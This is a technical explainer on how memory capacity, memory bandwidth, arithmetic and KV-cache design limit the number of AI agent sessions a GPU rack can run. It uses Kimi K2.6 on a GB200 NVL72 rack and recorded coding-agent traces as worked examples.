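# Which hardware metric sets how many AI researcher copies a chip stock can run

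## What running a copy of an AI researcher demands of a chip

Forecasts of automated AI research often estimate how many copies of a capable model a company or country could run at once on the chips it owns. The usual method is to convert the chip stock into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent (based on the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 chip), and divide by what one copy needs. That need is difficult to estimate because a copy uses memory as well as arithmetic. The chip has to store everything the copy has read and written so far and move it to the processor repeatedly.

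A copy is one live agent session of a model, with its own working history, producing tokens at a stated speed. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the result goes back to the model. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. All copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training produced, and differ only in their histories.

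Until someone fixes the model, the length of the history and the speed, the question "how many copies?" has no answer. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, does fix a speed. It expects a leading company to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second, on 6% of its computing resources. That is roughly 670 tokens per second for each copy, where today's coding agents manage a few dozen. (Restating copies as human workers, as Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* does, adds a further conversion with its own problems.)

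The length of a session's history matters just as much. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many output tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, as of late 2025, could produce with a single open model. The estimate was 20 billion per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, and 500 million per second with 128,000. At 35 tokens per second per session, the same chips could run at most about 570 million sessions with the shorter input and 14 million with the longer. Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange with entirely new input. Agents reuse most of their earlier work, so the drop is probably less steep for them, though still large.

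### One agent turn

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected 4,265 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. They split each session into steps, where a step is one call to the model plus the tool calls that come out of it. The median step carries 119,000 tokens of old history, adds 875 new tokens and produces 214 tokens of output. (These are separate medians, so no single step need look exactly like this, but they make a fair specimen.)

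Suppose the agent runs a test suite and gets back 875 tokens of error messages. The first stage is prefill, in which the model processes all the new tokens together. Each layer computes "keys" and "values" for every new token, which the model uses to find relevant earlier context when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Because prefill processes hundreds of tokens at once, it keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy.

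In the next phase, decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the one before. For each of the 214 output tokens, the processor has to read the weights and the 120,000 tokens of cached history from memory. The last tokens form a command, such as a file edit. The agent software executes it and sends back the result, which starts the next step. Decode usually takes most of the model's time. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code on two open models of about 30 billion weights, and decode accounted for 91.0–98.6% of the time spent in the model.

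Reading the full weights to produce a single token would be very wasteful, so servers use batching, which advances many sessions by one token each in the same pass. One read of the weights serves every session in the batch, but each session has a different history, which must be read separately. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the memory left for KV caches also limits how many sessions can be batched.

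Most large open models use mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a small part of the weights. In Kimi K2.6, for instance, every layer but one has 384 blocks of weights ("experts"), and a token passes through 8 of them plus one that all tokens use. This cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of about thirty. It reduces memory traffic much less in a large batch, because different sessions use different experts. If experts were chosen at random, 100 sessions would together use about 88% of the experts in a layer, so the processor would have to read nearly all the weights.

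While a tool runs, the session needs no arithmetic or memory traffic, but its KV cache still has to be stored somewhere. Zhu and colleagues found that tools took about 60% of the time between a person's request and the final answer, and the model took about 40%.

### What recorded sessions look like

The most detailed public record of this workload comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark in August that replays real agent sessions on different makers' chips. The firm's staff routed their agents through a proxy that logged the length and timing of every request. The published set has 393 Claude Code sessions, each with at least 20 requests. It omits the text but preserves the pattern of repetition in it.

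In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model of about 1.6 trillion weights, the requests had these lengths:

| Tokens per request | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 88,000 | 272,000 | 675,000 |
| Output | 413 | 2,200 | 8,600 |

At the medians, an agent takes in about 200 tokens for each one it writes. Nearly all of that input is repetition, because a language model keeps nothing between calls and the agent software sends the whole history every time. Yuan and colleagues write this as a recurrence in which the context for each call is the previous call's context, followed by the model's output and the tool's results. The earlier part does not change, and a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the old cache entries stay valid. Reusing them is called prefix caching. In the example step above, it reduces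 the number of tokens the server has to prefill from almost 120,000 to 875, a factor of about 137.

How often the cache can be reused depends on the length of the gaps between steps. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the cache supplied 97.5% of input tokens when a step followed a tool result, but 84.4% when it followed a message from a person. People stop to read and think, and meanwhile the provider clears the cache to make room. Misses began after about five idle minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. An AI researcher working alone would not wait for people, but it might well wait for experiments, and an hour-long training run would also empty the cache.

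An agent does not always have a single growing history. When a session nears the model's maximum length, the software replaces the history with a summary and continues from there; Zhu and colleagues saw this in 9.7% of sessions. Agents also launch subagents, helpers that start with a fresh context and typically last a couple of minutes. About 44% of the AgentX sessions had them. Each subagent has its own history, so it counts as a copy while it lasts. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* instead defines "concurrency" as the number of top-level agents, so the server may be handling more requests than that at any moment.

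None of these sessions are of autonomous AI research. They come from developers and analysts at work, and AgentX only includes sessions with at least 20 requests, which skews it toward long ones. Other collections have shorter histories. For example, Artificial Analysis, which also benchmarks AI systems, has a set of coding-agent sessions with a mean input of roughly 27,000 tokens, a third or less of the typical AgentX figure. An AI researcher that works unattended for days seems more likely to resemble the longer sessions, but nobody has published the data needed to check this.

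### The running example

The model and machine in Epoch AI's study are a convenient example for working through the limits. The model is Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026 and which Epoch AI then ranked as the most capable open model. The machine is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips joined by fast links. Epoch AI also sets a minimum speed of 35 tokens per second per session, which is close to what users of current agents get. Zhu and colleagues measured median speeds of 46.8 tokens per second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex, including the wait for the first token.

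Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card lists 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token, in 61 layers with 64 attention heads. The active figure matches a count based on the dimensions that SemiAnalysis took from the configuration file of a later model with the same architecture. One expert has about 44 million weights, and each token uses nine experts in each of 60 layers, which makes 23.8 billion. The attention weights, the one layer without experts and the output stage bring the total to about 32 billion.

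A trillion weights at 4 bits (half a byte) each occupy 500 GB. The model's published dimensions imply something nearer 590 GB, because Moonshot AI leaves some parts of the model at higher precision and each group of 32 four-bit weights needs its own scaling factor. The difference is under 1% of the rack's memory, so Epoch AI's round figure is accurate enough for counting copies.

The number of attention heads matters because each head searches the history separately. A conventional cache would hold keys and values for all 64 heads, more than 16,000 numbers per token in every layer. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version with 576 numbers. At one byte each, over 61 layers, this comes to about 35 KB per token. A history of 88,000 tokens, the AgentX median, therefore takes 3.1 GB, and the 119,000 tokens of the specimen step take 4.2 GB. Decode reads the whole history again for each of the step's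 214 output tokens, so the processor reads about 900 GB of history to write some 160 words.

Kimi K2.6 is no longer large for a frontier model. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, which Quilici and colleagues put in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. The running example therefore probably overestimates how many copies of the best current systems a chip stock can run.

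### Four quantities and the smallest limit

Four hardware properties determine how many such sessions a rack can run. Fast memory here means HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The figures come from NVIDIA.

| Quantity | What it measures | What copies use it for | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | Arithmetic operations per second | Running tokens through the weights and comparing them with the history | 720 PFLOP/s at 4 bit |
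| Memory capacity | Bytes that fit in HBM | One set of weights, plus a KV cache for each copy | 13.4 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | Bytes per second between HBM and processor | Reading weights and histories for every output token | 576 TB/s |
| Link speed | Bytes per second between chips | Sending tokens to the chips that hold their experts | 130 TB/s |

A PFLOP/s is a million billion operations per second. NVIDIA also advertises 1,440 PFLOP/s at 4-bit precision, but that figure applies only if the chip can skip a fixed share of zeros among the weights. The lower figure is consistent with the 10,000 TFLOP/s per chip that SemiAnalysis lists for ordinary calculations.

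The number of copies is the smallest of the numbers that the four resources allow:

N = min(N_capacity, N_bandwidth, N_arithmetic, N_links)

Each term subtracts what the model uses regardless of the number of copies from what the rack supplies, then divides the remainder by what one copy uses. For capacity, the weights take 0.5 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB, leaving 12.9 TB for histories. For bandwidth, if each pass yields one token per session, running at 35 tokens per second requires reading all the weights 35 times a second, which uses 17.5 TB/s of the rack's 576 TB/s.

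Taking the minimum makes sense because the resources work in parallel, and spare capacity in one does not make up for a shortage in another. Epoch AI similarly counts the time for a pass through the model as the longer of the arithmetic time and the data movement time, since the chip can load the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer.

Which term is smallest depends on how fast each copy runs and how long its history is, neither of which a count of copies specifies. Doubling the speed of every copy roughly halves N_bandwidth and N_arithmetic but does not change N_capacity. Doubling the length of each history halves N_capacity and roughly halves N_bandwidth. It also reduces N_arithmetic, because each new token has to be compared with everything before it. In Kimi K2.6, those comparisons take more arithmetic than the work on the weights well before a history reaches 88,000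 tokens.

Nvidia's newer GB300 rack has 50% more 4-bit arithmetic speed and about 54% more memory than the GB200 rack, but the same 576 TB/s of memory bandwidth. One GB300 rack therefore equals one and a half GB200 racks in 4-bit arithmetic, but it runs no more copies than a single GB200 rack when bandwidth limits the number of copies.

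## Memory capacity: how many agent histories fit

A session's KV cache takes up memory from its first token until the server deletes it, even while the session is idle. The number of sessions that fit depends on how long their histories are and how many bytes the model stores per token. Bytes per token vary by a factor of about a hundred between models, and a bigger model does not always need more.

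### Bytes per token

Multi-head attention, the original design, stores a separate key and value for every attention head in each layer. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key and value. Latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses, stores a single compressed vector per token, from which the model can recover what every head needs, plus a short vector that encodes the token's position. The cache per token comes to:

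- multi-head attention: 2 × H × d × L × b
- grouped-query attention: 2 × G × d × L × b
- latent attention: (c + r) × L × b

H is the number of heads, G the number of key-value pairs they share, d the length of one key or value, L the number of layers and b the bytes per stored number. For latent attention, c is the length of the compressed vector and r the length of the position vector.

*Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives figures for two older models. In Llama 3 70B, 64 heads share 8 key-value pairs, so the cache is an eighth of the size it would be with multi-head attention. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads and uses latent attention, which makes its cache 57 times smaller than it would be with multi-head attention.

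For Kimi K2.6, c is 512 and r is 64, so the model stores 576 numbers per layer for each token. At 8 bits per number, this comes to the 35 KB per token in the running example. With multi-head attention and keys of 128 numbers, the same model would need about 1 MB per token.

A much smaller model can need more cache memory per token. *TripleKV* (Jaiswal, Franke et al., 2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a grouped-query model with 30 billion weights. Its cache takes about 96 KiB per token, nearly three times as much as Kimi K2.6's, although Kimi K2.6 has over thirty times as many weights. Part of the difference is that the Qwen cache uses 16-bit numbers, but it would still be larger at 8 bits.

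### Sessions per rack

With the weights loaded, a GB200 rack has 12.9 TB of HBM free, enough for about 367 million tokens of history at 35 KB each. Dividing that total by the session length in tokens gives the number of copies that fit. The lower two rows show the results if Kimi K2.6 had an older type of attention.

| Attention design | Cache per token | Sessions of 8,000 tokens | 88,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
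|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent (actual) | 35 KB | 46,000 | 4,200 | 2,900 |
| Grouped-query, 8 pairs | 125 KB | 12,900 | 1,200 | 810 |
| Multi-head | 1 MB | 1,600 | 150 | 100 |

When histories are short, token throughput limits the number of sessions before memory capacity does. Epoch AI estimates that a rack serving 8,000-token requests produces about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for some 11,400 sessions at 35 tokens per second. Those sessions would leave three quarters of the cache space empty. With 128,000-token requests, memory capacity becomes a serious constraint.

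The limit on memory capacity is also easy to overlook, because engineers usually ask whether arithmetic or bandwidth is holding a server back. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, point out that a server can be using little of either. Once histories fill the memory, the server cannot add sessions to the batch, so its arithmetic units and memory links stay partly idle. They note that a coding agent's history can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes passes a million. At 300,000 tokens per session, the rack would hold about 1,200 sessions if Kimi K2.6 accepted histories that long, which it does not.

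The 2,900 figure is an upper bound for sessions with entirely separate histories. Servers do not give all their memory to weights and caches. The recipe for running Moonshot AI's model in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, limits them to 90% of each chip's memory, which would reduce the count to about 2,600. The calculation also treats the rack's memory as one pool, but in many set-ups each chip has its own. Quilici and colleagues describe a test of another model, MiniMax M3, on four GB200 chips with 32 sessions. The server found only 28.8% of the input in cache, when 96% was possible, because it had to process a session's history again whenever the session moved to a different chip.

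Sharing cache lets more copies fit in memory. vLLM labels each block of cache by its content and everything before it, so sessions with an identical opening can use the same blocks. If a lab started thousands of AI researchers from the same 100,000-token briefing, each would need its own memory only for what came afterwards. With 28,000 tokens of separate history per copy, the rack would hold about 13,000 copies instead of 2,900.

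### The B300 and B200 comparison

The best public evidence on the effect of memory capacity comes from two runs in the AgentX benchmark. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B200 chips and on eight B300 chips, which have 50% more HBM.

| | Eight B200s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent top-level agents | 196 | 384 |
| Cache working set in HBM | 22 million tokens | 43 million tokens |
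| Cache hit rate in HBM | 73% | 91% |
| Additional hits in DRAM | nearly 20% | 1.4% |

With V4 Pro, a server with eight B300s held about twice as much history as one with eight B200s, despite having only about 50% more memory, mostly because the model's weights take up the same amount of space on both. Going by the rack figures, the eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of HBM and the eight B300s about 2.3 TB. V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take at least 0.8 TB at 4 bits, which leaves roughly 0.7 TB on the B200 server and 1.5 TB on the B300 server. In a full rack running Kimi K2.6, the weights use a small part of the total memory, so capacity grows nearly in proportion to memory. A GB300 rack has 54% more memory and holds about 57% more sessions.

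It is unclear why the B300s had a higher hit rate, since both servers had room for about 112,000 tokens per top-level agent. A larger memory pool may work better when several sessions grow at once, but these runs can't confirm that because they differed in both memory and number of sessions. Relative to total cost of ownership, the two servers performed similarly, and the B300's main advantage was higher maximum throughput.

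The older H200 could also serve V4 Pro to a small number of agents with competitive performance per dollar. At high throughput it fell behind because it had too little HBM. Moving caches to ordinary memory did not solve this, because delays became unreasonably long as the number of users grew.

### Where a history goes while the agent waits

In the AgentX sessions, the median gap between steps was 3.84 seconds, and about 10% of gaps lasted more than a minute. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied these sessions and those in *TraceLab* for *Idleness is Relative*, and found that 44% to 72% of gaps lasted two seconds or less, but the longer gaps made up 99% of waiting time. Agents tend to make quick calls in bursts that typically last about 20 seconds, then wait for something slow, such as a test suite, a subagent or a person. An AI researcher waiting for a training run would be an extreme case.

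The server can keep the history in HBM, move it to DRAM (the server's ordinary memory) or to an SSD, or delete it and recompute it later. For the specimen step's 119,000 tokens, which take 4.2 GB in Kimi K2.6, the costs are roughly these:

| Treatment | Transfer speed | Delay on return | Cost during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in HBM | None needed | None | Space that another session could use |
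| Move to DRAM | Up to about 64 GB/s over PCIe 5.0 | 0.07 seconds or more | DRAM space |
| Move to SSD | 2–5 GB/s | 0.8–2.1 seconds | SSD space, which is plentiful |
| Delete | None needed | A full prefill of 119,000 tokens | None |

Jaiswal and colleagues report the SSD speeds for their server. A deleted history has to be recomputed, which can take much longer than reloading a saved one. Quilici and colleagues cite a test in which reloading 32,000 tokens from DRAM took about 0.32 seconds and recomputing them took about 2.5 seconds. The gap widens with longer histories because transfer time grows in proportion to length, while attention computation grows with the square of length.

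On these numbers, a server should leave the cache in place during a quick file read and move it out during anything slow. But a tool's running time is not known in advance. Xia and colleagues note that the same shell command might finish in a fraction of a second or run for minutes. Their scheduler, MORI, ranks agents by the share of recent time they have spent waiting, rather than predicting individual calls. It keeps the caches of the busiest agents in HBM and those of the next busiest in DRAM, and deletes the rest if memory is short. Under high load, its throughput averaged 64% higher than that of the best alternative with offloading.

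When Xia and colleagues moved 60% of the HBM share of the cache to DRAM, keeping total cache space constant, MORI still produced 24% more than the best alternative did with the original split. For agents that spend much of their time waiting, DRAM can evidently replace a good part of the more expensive HBM.

But the DRAM has to be large enough. *EfficientAgent* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that, on the same coding workload, offloading to DRAM sped up one deployment, slowed down another and made no difference to a third. While one agent waits, the server goes through the histories of all the others, and if DRAM cannot hold them all, each history is overwritten shortly before its agent needs it again. With enough DRAM for all the histories, the server recomputed 93% fewer input tokens and finished the work in 39% less time.

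Most servers make the shortage worse by copying everything in HBM to DRAM, which is why Quilici and colleagues recommend 1.5 to 3 times as much DRAM as HBM cache. The vLLM recipe for Kimi K2.6 reserves 220 GiB of DRAM per chip by default, which would be about 17 TB across 72 chips. That would fit 3,800 more sessions of 128,000 tokens if DRAM held only histories that were not in HBM, but only about 900 more if it also held a copy of the full 12.9 TB in HBM.

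Jaiswal and colleagues ran up to 20 agents on one H100 chip with 32 GiB of HBM free for the agents' cached histories, which totalled 127 GiB. However many agents they started, the chip processed only 4 to 9 requests at a time, and at worst half the agents were stalled while their histories loaded. Their system, TripleKV, estimates when each agent's tool call will finish and copies that agent's history from SSD to DRAM shortly before. This cut the share of requests that had to wait for the SSD from 45–76% to under 10%. TripleKV doesn't copy the history into HBM early, because reserving space there for an agent still waiting on a tool would delay agents that are ready to run.

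SSDs are the natural place to store agent histories during waits of an hour or more. The cache losses at five minutes and one hour in the *TraceLab* data reflect what those providers chose to keep, and other choices are possible. For example, DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a store on SSD or in host memory where the main part of each history is guaranteed to remain for at least 72 hours.

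Moving the histories of waiting agents to SSD lets a rack support more AI researchers. Suppose each copy works for 20 minutes of every hour and waits 40 minutes for an experiment. Room in HBM for 2,900 histories is then enough to serve about 8,700 copies. The other 5,800 histories take up 26 TB of SSD space, and bringing every copy back once an hour requires reading about 11 GB per second across the whole rack, which a few SSDs can supply. The number of researchers with a project under way is then three times the number working at any moment, so forecasters need to specify which number they mean.

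### Ways to make the history smaller

With sparse attention, the model reads only part of the history for each new token. This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic, but by itself it saves no space, because the model might need any part of the history for a later token. Merging cache entries does save space. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), about half of V4 Pro's layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, and the other half merge every 128. At a million tokens, V4 Pro's cache is 10% the size of that of its predecessor, V3.2, and about 2% the size of a typical grouped-query cache at 16 bits.

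Merging loses detail, so every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens in full. Saving uncompressed entries for the whole history would take about eight times as much disk space as saving the compressed ones, so the server has to save them selectively or recompute some when a session resumes. Any loss of quality from compression is hard to detect from outside. V4 Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context benchmarks, but the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of compression.

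DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, also shares caches between layers, with only four full-history caches for its 40 layers. Three store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 356 bytes and consists of 512 numbers at 4 bits each, their scaling factors and a short search key. The caches therefore take 890 bytes per token, about a fortieth of what Kimi K2.6 uses. A GB200 rack storing the model's weights at 4 or 8 bits could also hold more than 110,000 histories of 128,000 tokens each. Arithmetic or bandwidth would limit the number of copies well before memory did.

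The developers note that sharing one selection of tokens across the whole network limits performance, so some layers run a new search of the shared cache. They report that the model matches leading closed systems on standard agent benchmarks but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. This gap probably has more to do with the model's size than with its cache, but it is a reason not to treat 110,000 sessions of this model as 110,000 of the best available researchers.

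Linear-attention layers replace the growing list of keys and values with a state of fixed size, which the model updates at every token. A fixed state cannot preserve every detail of an unlimited history, so designers keep some ordinary attention layers as well. Kimi K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 latent-attention layers, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its growing cache at 22.9 GiB per million tokens at 16 bits. At 8 bits that would be about 12 KB per token, a third of Kimi K2.6's. The rack could then hold up to 7,600 sessions of 128,000 tokens, or fewer once the fixed states are counted. On capacity alone, more copies of Kimi K3 fit than of its predecessor, even though it has nearly three times as many weights.

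Linear layers, however, make cache reuse less flexible. A server can cut an ordinary cache at any token and continue from there. *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) explains that a server can resume a linear layer only from a saved checkpoint and must recompute everything after it. In AMD's serving software, saving checkpoints indiscriminately cut throughput by 17.5% on traffic that never reused them, though Quilici and colleagues report that spacing them out avoided the loss.

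**Cache quantization**, which stores each number in fewer bits, is the simplest way to shrink the cache. *KV Cache Offloading for Context-Intensive Tasks* (2026) describes it as already widespread in industry. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves the cache, and the Kimi K2.6 figures already include that step. Going to 4 bits nearly halves it again. DeepSeek calls the resulting loss of quality marginal, but it trained V4.1-Flash to work with a 4-bit cache and kept the most recent tokens at 8 bits because they proved sensitive to rounding. An operator who rounded an existing model's cache to 4 bits without such training might lose more quality.

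A smaller cache does not raise output in proportion. *MLAfication* (2026) converts grouped-query models to latent attention, which in one set of tests raised output by 3–55% with a 16-bit cache and 7–111% with an 8-bit cache, depending on the load.

**Context compaction.** The agent software can also shorten the history by replacing it with a summary. Suppose a summary leaves 20,000 tokens and the history then grows steadily to 256,000, about the most that Kimi K2.6 accepts. The average length is then 138,000 tokens, and the rack holds about 2,700 sessions. Compacting at 128,000 tokens instead lowers the average to 74,000 and raises the count to about 5,000. Writing the summary and processing it as new input takes little time. The effect on quality depends on what the summary omits. If it omits why the agent rejected an approach, the agent may try that approach again, unless it wrote the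 reason in a file and checks the file first.

### Whether longer histories use up the saving

Developers shrink the cache partly to allow longer histories. DeepSeek says V4's smaller cache makes million-token contexts routine. So the number of copies need not rise as the cache per token falls. One way to test this is to calculate how long a history would have to be to use as much memory as 128,000 tokens do in Kimi K2.6.

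| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Length that fills 4.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8 bit | 35 KB | 4.5 GB | 128,000 |
| Kimi K3, if stored at 8 bit | 12 KB | 1.6 GB | 370,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | 0.46 GB | 1.3 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.11 GB | 5.1 million |

Longer histories could easily use up the memory saved by Kimi K3. In the AgentX runs with V4 Pro, one request in ten already had more than 272,000 input tokens, and agents that work for days without supervision could plausibly average more than that. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts at most a million tokens, which is too few to use up its saving. A session of that length needs only 0.89 GB, so a GB200 rack would still hold about five times as many of them as it holds 128,000-token sessions of Kimi K2.6.

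## Memory bandwidth: how fast the copies run

A rack with room for 4,200 histories may not be able to run 4,200 agents at a useful speed. With more sessions or longer histories, the processor has to read more on each decode pass, which slows every copy in the batch.

### The time for one pass

A pass takes about as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement:

t_pass = max(t_arithmetic, t_data)

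t_data = (bytes of weights + B × bytes of history per session) ÷ memory bandwidth

B is the number of sessions in the batch. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) builds a detailed cost model around this maximum, and Epoch AI worked it out for Kimi K2.6 on the GB200 rack. Reading the 500 GB of weights at 576 TB/s takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and each session with 8,000 tokens of history adds about 0.5 microseconds. A batch of 1,000 such sessions therefore takes about 1.4 milliseconds per pass, more than half of it spent reading the weights.

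With histories of 88,000 tokens, the AgentX median, each session adds about 5.4 microseconds and the same batch needs 6.2 milliseconds. Since each session gets one token per pass, its speed falls from about 730 tokens per second to 160. (Real servers are several times slower than either figure.)

### Arithmetic intensity

Whether arithmetic or data movement takes longer depends on **arithmetic intensity**, the number of operations the processor performs for each byte it reads. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, gives the standard "roofline" formula for the speed a chip can reach:

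operations per second = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The two limits meet where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. For the GB200 rack at 4 bits, this is 720 PFLOP/s ÷ 576 TB/s, or 1,250 operations per byte. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bound vs compute bound* uses the usual terms, calling work below this balance point memory bound and work above it compute bound.

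A single session is far below the balance point. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte, and the chip does two operations with it (a multiplication and an addition), or 4 operations per byte. Each additional session that uses the same weight adds another 4, so about 310 sessions would reach the balance point if each used all the weights. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, gave a figure of around 300 for most GPUs and said it had stayed fairly stable over several generations.

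A mixture-of-experts design raises the balance point, because each session uses only a small fraction of the weights that the chip has to read. Kimi K2.6 has about 31 times as many weights as it uses per token, so its balance point for the weights is about 9,800 sessions. A GB200 rack cannot hold that many histories of 88,000 tokens each.

Batching does not raise attention's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read, because each new session adds its own history to read along with its own arithmetic. Erdil shows that in grouped-query attention this intensity depends only on the number of heads that share a key-value pair and on the number format. With eight heads per pair and 16-bit numbers, it is 8 operations per byte, while an H100 needs about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy. In Kimi K2.6, all 64 heads work on the same compressed vector, which gives about 240 operations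 per byte at 8 bits. Keeping the arithmetic units busy at that precision takes about 625, so decode is still memory bound, but by a much smaller margin.

*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split in measurements of small, older models running on an H100. Larger batches raised the arithmetic intensity of the weight multiplications but left that of attention almost unchanged. Going from 1 session to 256 raised the output of one model with 2.7 billion weights by a factor of only 33.8. Attention spent over half its cycles waiting for data in these tests, although many engineers had assumed that output levels off because the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity.

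### Economies of scale

Erdil argued early on that batching gives large operators an economy of scale. In one example, 20 H100s run a model that uses all 1.6 trillion of its 8-bit weights for every token. For a single user, reading the weights takes about 27 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes about 0.05, so the arithmetic units are idle 99.8% of the time. A provider with many users reads the weights once for all of them, so someone running the model alone might pay a thousand times as much per token.

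By Pope's rule, an operator running a DeepSeek model needs a batch of 2,000 to 3,000 sessions. At about 64 passes per second, 2,000 sessions produce 128,000 tokens per second, which Pope compared to a thousandth of the traffic Google had announced for Gemini.

With long histories, the gains from larger batches level off sooner. At 88,000 tokens per session, Kimi K2.6 has to read 3.1 GB of history for each output token, whatever the batch size, plus a share of the weights. That share is about 10 GB in a batch of ten (which needs only a fifth of the experts), 0.5 GB in a batch of 1,000 and 0.1 GB when the rack is full. Each copy in a batch of ten therefore needs about four times as much memory traffic as a copy on a full rack, but in a batch of 1,000 it needs only about 12% more. An organisation that can keep one rack busy with long-running agents already gets most of the benefit of batching,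 so a lab with a thousand racks gains little more from it.

### Reading the whole memory

If memory is full and the processor reads all of it on every pass, the number of passes per second cannot exceed memory bandwidth divided by memory capacity. This limit does not depend on the model's size or the length of the histories.

| Machine | Fast memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read it all | Most passes per second |
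|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 23 ms | 43 |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 576 TB/s | 36 ms | 28 |
| H100 chip | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 42 |
| Rubin chip | 288 GB | about 20 TB/s | 14 ms | 69 |

The figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, come from Pope. Erdil did the same calculation for the H100 to show that more memory would not help a server running faster than about 41 tokens per second.

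*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) got nearly the same number from a fuller model of inference. Its baseline chip has 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, so it can read its full memory about 42 times per second. When sessions of 128,000 tokens filled the memory, each ran at 41 to 43 tokens per second, for three language models and for systems of 8 to 128 chips. With sessions of 4,000 tokens, the speed was sometimes lower. DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17 tokens per second on the largest system, where so many sessions fit that arithmetic became the limit instead of bandwidth.

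The ratio also determines whether capacity or bandwidth runs out first. If each copy needs fewer than 43 passes per second, a GB200 rack runs out of memory capacity first, and above 43 it runs out of bandwidth first. At Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second, capacity is the limit for the GB200 rack and bandwidth is the limit for the GB300. At that speed, a GB300 rack can read only 16.5 TB per pass, so sessions that are generating tokens can't use the other 4.2 TB of its memory.

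That memory could still hold the histories of agents that are waiting for tools, since the processor doesn't have to read those histories on each pass. Tools took 60% of the time in the *TraceLab* sessions. If the same share of the histories in a full GB200 rack belonged to waiting agents, the processor would have to read only 5.7 TB per pass, and the ceiling would rise from 43 to about 100 passes per second.

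Sparse attention is a bigger exception, since it reduces what the processor reads but not what memory has to hold. *ANOR* (2026) and *HiSparse* (2026) start from this mismatch. If Kimi K2.6 could work from 2,000 selected tokens out of each 88,000, a full rack would read about 0.8 TB per pass, plus whatever it reads to find those tokens, instead of 13.4 TB. Bandwidth would then allow several hundred passes per second, and memory capacity would limit how many copies the rack could run. *HiSparse* therefore moves the full histories out of HBM into a larger, slower tier. DeepSeek has published its sparse attention method, but Pope said it was hard to know what other labs use.

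Shared histories can make the bandwidth limit worse. The rack fits 13,000 copies when they share a 100,000-token briefing, but if the server reads the briefing separately for each copy, it moves 58 TB per pass and manages only about 10 passes per second. To avoid this, the server needs attention software that reads the shared part once for a whole group of sessions.

### Speculative decoding

The bound limits passes, and a pass can produce more than one token per session. Most large providers probably use speculative decoding to do this, according to Epoch AI. A small, fast "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks the guesses together. Erdil sets out the procedure:

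1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say four, and the server records the probability q it gave to each.
2. The main model processes all four in a single pass and computes its own probability p for each.
3. Going from left to right, the server accepts each token with probability min(1, p/q). A token that the main model considers at least as likely as the draft model did always passes.
4. At the first rejection, the server discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the main model's distribution, adjusted to correct for the draft model's bias.
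5. The draft model continues from the new end of the text.

The adjustment in the fourth stage gives the output exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had written every token itself. The saving comes from the second stage, which reads the weights and the session's history once for four positions. Batching does not let sessions share reads of their histories, so speculative decoding is especially useful for agents with long histories.

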